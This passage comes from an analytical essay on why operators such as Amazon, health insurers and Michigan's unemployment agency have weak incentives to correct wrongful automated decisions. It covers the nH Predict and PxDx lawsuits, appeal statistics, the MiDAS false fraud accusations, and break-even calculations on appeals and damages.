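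Amazon could also remove only the disputed listing, hold back enough money to cover refunds, and let the seller keep selling everything else while someone phones the supplier to check an invoice. A fraudster would then have less to gain from staying. This wouldn't suit an account that exists only to sell fakes, but Account Health Assurance shows that Amazon can investigate without suspending the account, at least when it already trusts the seller.

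### Sellers who can take their customers with them

A well-known brand suspended by Amazon can often keep selling through its own website and other shops, while a charger reseller may have no customers elsewhere. Suspending the brand would therefore hurt Amazon more than suspending the reseller would, and hurt the seller less. This gives Amazon the strongest reason to check the cases of sellers who could best survive a mistake. Ride-hailing drivers differ less in this way, since few passengers would follow a particular driver to another app.

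It is also easier to test whether replaceability affects appeals with sellers than with drivers. A driver shortage raises the value of most drivers at once, and it also changes fares, waiting times and the kind of people who apply. On a marketplace, researchers can compare sellers who face the same accusation on the same day and have the same rating and sales, but differ in whether they own a unique brand or resell a common product. If Amazon more often warns the brand owners before suspending them, or spends longer on their appeals, replaceability probably explains the difference. Amazon has the records to check this, and a regulator could ask for them.

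## Health insurance denials and false benefit-fraud accusations

Most of the operators described so far lose something when they wrongly turn a person away, even if only a few dollars in commission or advertising revenue. A health insurer that wrongly refuses a claim keeps money it owes, and a benefits agency that wrongly accuses someone of fraud can collect a penalty as well. Neither gains by looking for its own errors, so corrections depend on people who appeal, outside reviewers and courts.

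### When an error is worth money

For an insurer, L in the break-even rule (its loss from an uncorrected error) has to be reduced by the claim it keeps:

L = expected loss from customers leaving + expected penalties and bad publicity − the claim it doesn't pay

Suppose an insurer wrongly refuses a $2,000 claim. The patient has a 10% chance of switching insurers, which would cost the company $1,500 in future profit, and penalties and publicity cost it $50 on average. L is then $150 + $50 − $2,000, or −$1,800. Because L is negative, the insurer loses money by reviewing appeals, whatever share of them are justified.

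For a $100 claim, the same calculation gives an L of +$100, so this insurer should be willing to correct small errors and reluctant to correct large ones. This assumes patients are as likely to leave over $100 as over $2,000, which is doubtful. The insurer can also gain when a patient leaves, since someone who needs months of treatment may cost more than she pays in premiums.

### Refusals and appeals in two markets

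The best public figures come from KFF, a health policy research organization. *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024* (KFF, 2026) covers the private plans that now insure more than half of the people on Medicare, the federal programme mainly for those over 65. These plans often require *prior authorization*, the insurer's approval before treatment. *Claims Denials and Appeals in ACA Marketplace Plans in 2024* (KFF, 2026) covers bills for treatment already given to people who buy their own insurance on HealthCare.gov, the federal marketplace.

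| 2024 | Medicare Advantage, requests before treatment | Marketplace plans, in-network claims after treatment |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Requests or claims | 52.8 million | 451 million |
| Refused, fully or partly | 4.1 million (7.7%) | about 85 million (19%) |
| Refusals that patients or providers appealed | 11.5% | about 0.3% |
| Appeals that succeeded | 80.7%, fully or partly | about 34% |

(KFF reports that marketplace insurers upheld 66% of appealed refusals, though the counts it prints give 63%.)

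Many of the denials behind the low marketplace appeal rate probably gave the patient nothing to appeal. Administrative problems, such as duplicate claims or missing information, made up 25% of the reasons insurers gave. Only 5% were about whether the treatment was medically necessary, and 36% were listed as "other". A successful appeal also doesn't prove that the first decision was careless, because the doctor may have left out a document the first time.

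Even so, many errors may go uncorrected. About 3.6 million of the Medicare Advantage refusals were never appealed. If one in ten of those was wrong, that would be about 360,000 errors, nearly as many as the roughly 380,000 refusals that insurers reversed.

Insurers also differ widely in what share of appealed refusals they reverse. Kaiser reversed 51% and Centene reversed 95.5%. An insurer that reverses nearly all of them may be receiving incomplete requests, or it may be refusing doubtful requests and approving them only when people appeal, which would save money on the rest.

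### What 1,000 wrong refusals are worth

The next table applies the 2024 rates to 1,000 patients whose claims the insurer should have paid. The assumptions are that each claim is for $2,000, that a review costs $100, and that these patients appeal and win at the average rates, though they may well do both more often. The table counts every successful appeal as a full payment and leaves out lost customers and any penalties.

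| | Medicare Advantage | Marketplace |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Appeals | 115 | 3 |
| Claims the insurer pays after an appeal | 93 | 1 |
| Cost of reviewing appeals | $11,500 | $300 |
| Insurer's gain from the 1,000 refusals | $1.80 million | $2.00 million |

If wrongly denied Medicare Advantage patients appealed three times as often and always won, the insurer would still gain about $1.28 million. An insurer that loses an appeal only has to pay what it already owed, so appeals alone can reduce the profit from a wrong refusal but can hardly turn it into a loss. To remove the $1.80 million gain, the insurer would have to pay a penalty of about $19,400 for each successful appeal, nearly ten times the claim. A flat charge like the £680 that British banks pay per ombudsman case would be far too small.

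The insurer doesn't always keep the money saved by refusing a claim. According to KFF, most insured Americans under 65 are in plans that their employers fund. In those plans, a refused claim saves the employer money, though an administrator that holds down costs may win more contracts. US law also makes insurers spend a minimum share of premiums on care and quality improvement or refund the difference. Some of the $1.80 million may come back as lower premiums, so it doesn't measure the loss to society, which is the treatment patients miss, the delays and the debts.

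### What automatic outside review changes

If a Medicare Advantage plan rejects an appeal, the case goes automatically to an independent reviewer, but marketplace patients have to request outside review themselves. They did so at least 5,881 times in 2024, about once for every 14,500 denied in-network claims, although some denials don't qualify for it. In a KFF survey, only 34% of marketplace patients knew they had a right to outside review, compared with 58% of people on Medicare.

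This difference could matter a lot to an insurer deciding how carefully to read an appeal. Suppose the outside reviewer catches 90% of errors and preparing the file costs the insurer $250. If review is automatic, wrongly rejecting an appeal over a $2,000 claim costs the insurer $2,050 on average, slightly more than paying the claim. If only 4% of patients take a rejected appeal further, as in the marketplace, the average cost falls to $82.

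The available evidence fits this. KFF's *Prior Authorization Metrics Provide New Insights into Insurer Practices, but Gaps Remain* (2026) compares the largest insurers' decisions on requests before treatment in 2025. They refused 12% of standard requests in Medicare Advantage and 18% in the marketplace, and reversed 67% and 43% of appealed refusals respectively. In Medicaid plans, which also lack automatic outside review, they reversed 47%. The inspector general of the US health department has suggested that automatic review may lead Medicare Advantage plans to look harder at the first appeal. That is a sensible explanation, but the three markets also differ in their patients, treatments and coverage rules. (The 67% also doesn't show a fall from 80.7% in 2024, because it covers fewer insurers and only standard requests.)

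Automatic review starts only after someone appeals, so it does not cover the 88.5% of Medicare Advantage denials that nobody appeals.

### UnitedHealth and nH Predict

Gene Lokken was 91 when he broke his leg and ankle. *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn't New* (Potter, 2026) reports that UnitedHealthcare covered about 19 days of his rehabilitation, and that his family then paid for nearly a year of care until he died. His estate is the lead plaintiff in a lawsuit over nH Predict, a program that estimates how much care a patient will need after a serious illness or injury by comparing them with similar past patients.

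The US District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Memorandum Opinion and Order* (2025) sets out the patients' allegations. The patients say UnitedHealth used the program in place of doctors, threatened to fire employees who didn't follow it, and knew that over 90% of claim denials were reversed on appeal. They also say that patients who won an appeal immediately received another denial, and that UnitedHealth paid the few appeals that reached the late stages so that none could go to court. No court has yet decided whether these allegations are true.

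UnitedHealth initially denied any use of nH Predict, according to the same ruling. Its subsidiary Optum told Becker's that the tool is a guide to what help a patient may need, and that coverage decisions follow Medicare's criteria and the terms of the plan. UnitedHealth's lawyers said use of the tool began in July 2019, so by 2026 the argument in court was about what it was for.

The 90% is the share of appealed denials that were reversed, as Potter explains, though news reports often call it an "error rate". Potter, a critic of the insurance industry, adds that only about 0.2% of patients appealed, according to the complaint. If that is right, the 90% describes about two patients in every thousand. Also according to the complaint, over 80% of prior authorization denials were reversed, which is about the average for all Medicare Advantage insurers. These figures therefore don't show that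 nH Predict makes more mistakes than the methods other insurers use.

Potter also cites internal documents in which naviHealth, the subsidiary that built the program, set a 2023 target of keeping rehabilitation stays within 1% of the projected days. This seems more informative than the 90% figure because, if employees had to meet that target, a person could have made every decision and still almost always followed the program.

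In February 2025 Judge John Tunheim dismissed most of the claims because federal Medicare law overrides them. He let the patients argue that UnitedHealth broke its contracts, which said that clinical staff and physicians would make the decisions. Patients normally have to finish a four-stage appeals process before they can sue, and none of these patients had. He waived that requirement, partly because the alleged cycle of repeated denials would make finishing the process nearly impossible. If courts always enforced the requirement, an insurer could keep its methods out of court by paying the few patients who persist.

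The US District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order* (March 2026) leaves open whether nH Predict decides coverage. It requires UnitedHealth to hand over documents about the savings it expected on care after hospital stays. It also cites a US Senate investigation that found UnitedHealth's denial rate for such care more than doubled after the company began using naviHealth and nH Predict. That fits the allegations, but the increase alone doesn't show how many of the extra denials were wrong.

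The US District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order* (2026) gives the plaintiffs until 31 December 2026 to ask to represent a larger class of patients, and the case should be ready for trial around 6 December 2027. *Plaintiffs' Response to Motion to Amend* (2026) measures damages partly by how much patients overpaid in premiums. Such damages could be large, but they would depend on how many people bought the insurance rather than how many claims UnitedHealth wrongly refused.

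### Cigna and PxDx

Cigna's PxDx system checks whether the diagnosis on a claim matches the tests and treatments Cigna accepts for it. Company doctors then signed off on refusals in batches, according to *How Cigna saves millions when its doctors reject claims without reading them* (2023), Consumer Action's summary of a ProPublica investigation. Former employees said that the tests and treatments typically cost a few hundred dollars, and that Cigna knew many patients would pay the bill to avoid the trouble of appealing.

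Patients' reluctance to appeal makes sense. If appealing a $300 bill takes three hours and succeeds 40% of the time, it earns the patient an average of $40 an hour, and many people would rather pay the bill than spend an evening on the phone.

The lawsuit that followed alleges that Cigna's doctors used PxDx to refuse more than 300,000 claims in two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each, which would total about 100 hours. Cigna told ProPublica that its reporting was "biased and incomplete" and that the system was designed to speed up payment for certain routine screenings. Hilton's *Plaintiff drops out of lawsuit accusing Cigna of improperly rejecting claims* reports that Cigna called the lawsuit "baseless" and said that only a small subset of services goes through PxDx. In its answer to the court, Cigna (2025) denies that PxDx is an "algorithm".

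One finding so far favours Cigna. In its *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants' Motion to Dismiss* (2025), the US District Court for the Eastern District of California concluded that PxDx hadn't reviewed the claims of three of the plaintiffs. A Cigna medical officer swore that patients receive a separate letter when PxDx leads to a denial, and Cigna had sent no such letters about these claims. The plaintiffs offered no contrary evidence.

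The judge also dismissed the claims for unpaid benefits, because the plaintiffs hadn't identified the plan terms that entitled them to the money. He let others argue that Cigna broke its duty to plan members, since the plans required a medical director to decide what was medically necessary. As Hong points out, the judge was deciding only whether this claim was plausible enough to continue, though Mondaq describes the ruling as a finding that Cigna abused its discretion.

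Two named plaintiffs remain, according to the parties' *Joint Stipulation and [Proposed] Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026). The parties proposed 29 October 2026 as the deadline for the plaintiffs to ask to represent a class, with a trial set for 30 November 2027. A second class action over PxDx is under way in Connecticut.

### Could AI-written appeals make insurers more careful?

A patient can now ask a chatbot to draft an appeal in minutes, which makes a $300 bill much more worth contesting. KFF notes that AI may help patients and doctors appeal, and may help prevent the administrative errors behind some denials. Its appeal figures don't record whether a person or a chatbot wrote each appeal, so they can't show how much difference AI has made.

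More appeals would change an insurer's first decisions only if denying claims became more expensive than paying them. The table shows what share of patients denied coverage would have to appeal, if 80% of appeals succeed, before paying valid claims immediately became cheaper for the insurer.

| Size of claim | Review costs the insurer $100 | Review costs the insurer $0.50 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| $100 | 56% | never |
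| $300 | 88% | never |
| $2,000 | never | never |

Making appeals easy to file could therefore protect patients with small bills, as long as the insurer still pays people to read them. If the insurer automates its reviews too, this pressure disappears, and the main result is more paperwork and payments to the patients who appealed. AI also makes it easier for patients without a good case to appeal. Shavell's work on court appeals suggests that reviewers can then infer less about who was wronged from the fact that someone appealed.

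Medicare Advantage data offer weak evidence of how insurers respond to more appeals. People appealed 7.5% of refusals in 2019 and 11.5% in 2024. If insurers had responded by approving the requests they were likely to lose on appeal, we would expect a smaller share of appeals to succeed. But more than 80% succeeded every year, and the refusal rate was about the same in 2024 as in 2022. The rise in appeals may have been too small to change insurers' behaviour. A better test would be to offer patients at randomly chosen hospitals an AI tool for drafting appeals, then check whether insurers began to refuse fewer of those hospitals' requests.

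### How Michigan accused 40,000 people of fraud

In 2010, after the 2008 recession, Michigan's unemployment agency owed the federal government $3.8 billion, according to the University of Michigan's STPP program (2024). In October 2013 the agency started using the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System, or MiDAS, to detect fraud. Over the next two years it used the system to accuse about 40,000 people of fraud without human supervision, according to a news report in the AI Incident Database.

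MiDAS looked for mismatches between workers' and employers' reports. If an employer reported only a quarterly total, the system could spread the wages evenly over every week. A worker might have earned $6,500 in the first five weeks of a 13-week quarter, lost the job, and claimed $300 a week for the other eight. Spreading the wages evenly gives $500 a week, so the worker seems to have hidden earnings in every week of unemployment. MiDAS then sent a questionnaire, often to an online account the worker no longer checked, and could treat a lack of response as grounds for finding fraud.

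The state demanded the benefits back with a penalty of up to four times the amount, plus interest. This worker could owe $12,000 before interest, made up of $2,400 in benefits and $9,600 in penalties. An electrician told Bridge Michigan that the state claimed he owed $13,000, and a woman near Detroit declared bankruptcy.

The agency later rechecked part of its caseload and found that 93% of the accusations were false, more than 20,000 in all. Another 30,000 from the same period were still unchecked when Boing Boing (2016) reported this, and the error rate among those may be different. The blog also reported that the fines went into a fund that the legislature used to balance the state budget. This use of the fines and the agency's debts meant that the state had little financial reason to notice that the system was wrong, though neither shows that anyone designed MiDAS to raise money.

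### Why few people appealed in time

State auditors found that appeals upheld the fraud finding only 8% of the time, according to Open Minds' *Michigan's Automated Unemployment Claims System Wrongly Accused At Least 20,000 Of Fraud* (2017). The 92% overturn rate is close to the 93% error rate, but nobody could have relied on the overturn rate as an estimate of errors before the agency rechecked its cases. Because so many appeals were justified, almost any operator that lost money from its own errors would have wanted to hear every appeal.

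Many people missed the chance to appeal. The auditors also found that in 2014 the agency had failed to give accused people proper notice, so they couldn't appeal in time. Someone who never saw the accusation might learn of it only when the state took money from a paycheck, and by then the deadline could have passed.

A human check before each accusation would have helped people who never knew they could appeal. At an assumed $50 each, checking 40,000 accusations would have cost $2 million, compared with about $50 million for the system itself. Bridge Michigan reported that the state later acknowledged it had failed to have a person double-check the computer's conclusions. Michigan Public's *State falsely penalizes thousands for unemployment benefits fraud* (2017) reported that by early 2017, staff had moved away from the automated system and the agency's director had been reassigned.

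### Compensation after nearly nine years

Some of the accused sued in 2015, in *Bauserman v. Unemployment Insurance Agency*. The state fought the suit until the Michigan Supreme Court ruled in the summer of 2022 that the plaintiffs could receive damages, according to Michigan Public (2022). That October the state agreed to pay $20 million, which the Michigan Attorney General (2022) called fair compensation. A judge gave final approval 15 months later.

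Only about 8,100 people were listed as eligible, so the settlement averaged roughly $2,500 each before lawyers' fees. It covered people whose money the state first took on or after 9 March 2015. Michigan allowed only six months to bring such a claim, which excluded people who had lost money earlier, even if the agency was clearly wrong. Some of them had another option, because the agency agreed in a separate federal settlement to review cases and reverse them where warranted.

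The $20 million comes to $500 for each of the 40,000 accusations. If officials in 2015 had discounted future costs at 5% a year, $500 due nine years later would have been worth about $320 to them. That is a very weak deterrent when the state could demand $12,000 from one person. The state also had to defend the case and return money it had wrongly collected, but most of those costs came late too.

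### Outside review or a lawsuit

| | Outside medical review | Lawsuit after the event |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Who must act first | The patient or doctor, by appealing to the insurer | Someone who has been harmed and finds a lawyer |
| When the operator pays | Soon after a successful appeal | Nearly nine years later in Michigan |
| What it pays | The claim it already owed | Compensation, which can exceed what it gained |
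| Who can benefit | People who appeal | Everyone in the class, including people who never appealed |

Outside review is much better for a patient who needs treatment next week, while a lawsuit is better suited to a fault that affects thousands of people, most of whom will never appeal. But because damages are delayed and uncertain, they have to be large to change what an operator does today. Suppose an insurer saves $2,000 by wrongly refusing a claim and has a 10% chance of paying damages four years later, about as long as the nH Predict case will have taken to become ready for trial. At the same 5% discount rate, the damages would have to be about $24,300 to cancel the gain, or about $31,000 with a nine-year delay.

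Even damages on that scale might do little to deter a public agency, because Michigan's taxpayers pay for the settlement, and the officials who chose to let MiDAS run unsupervised may have left long before it is paid.
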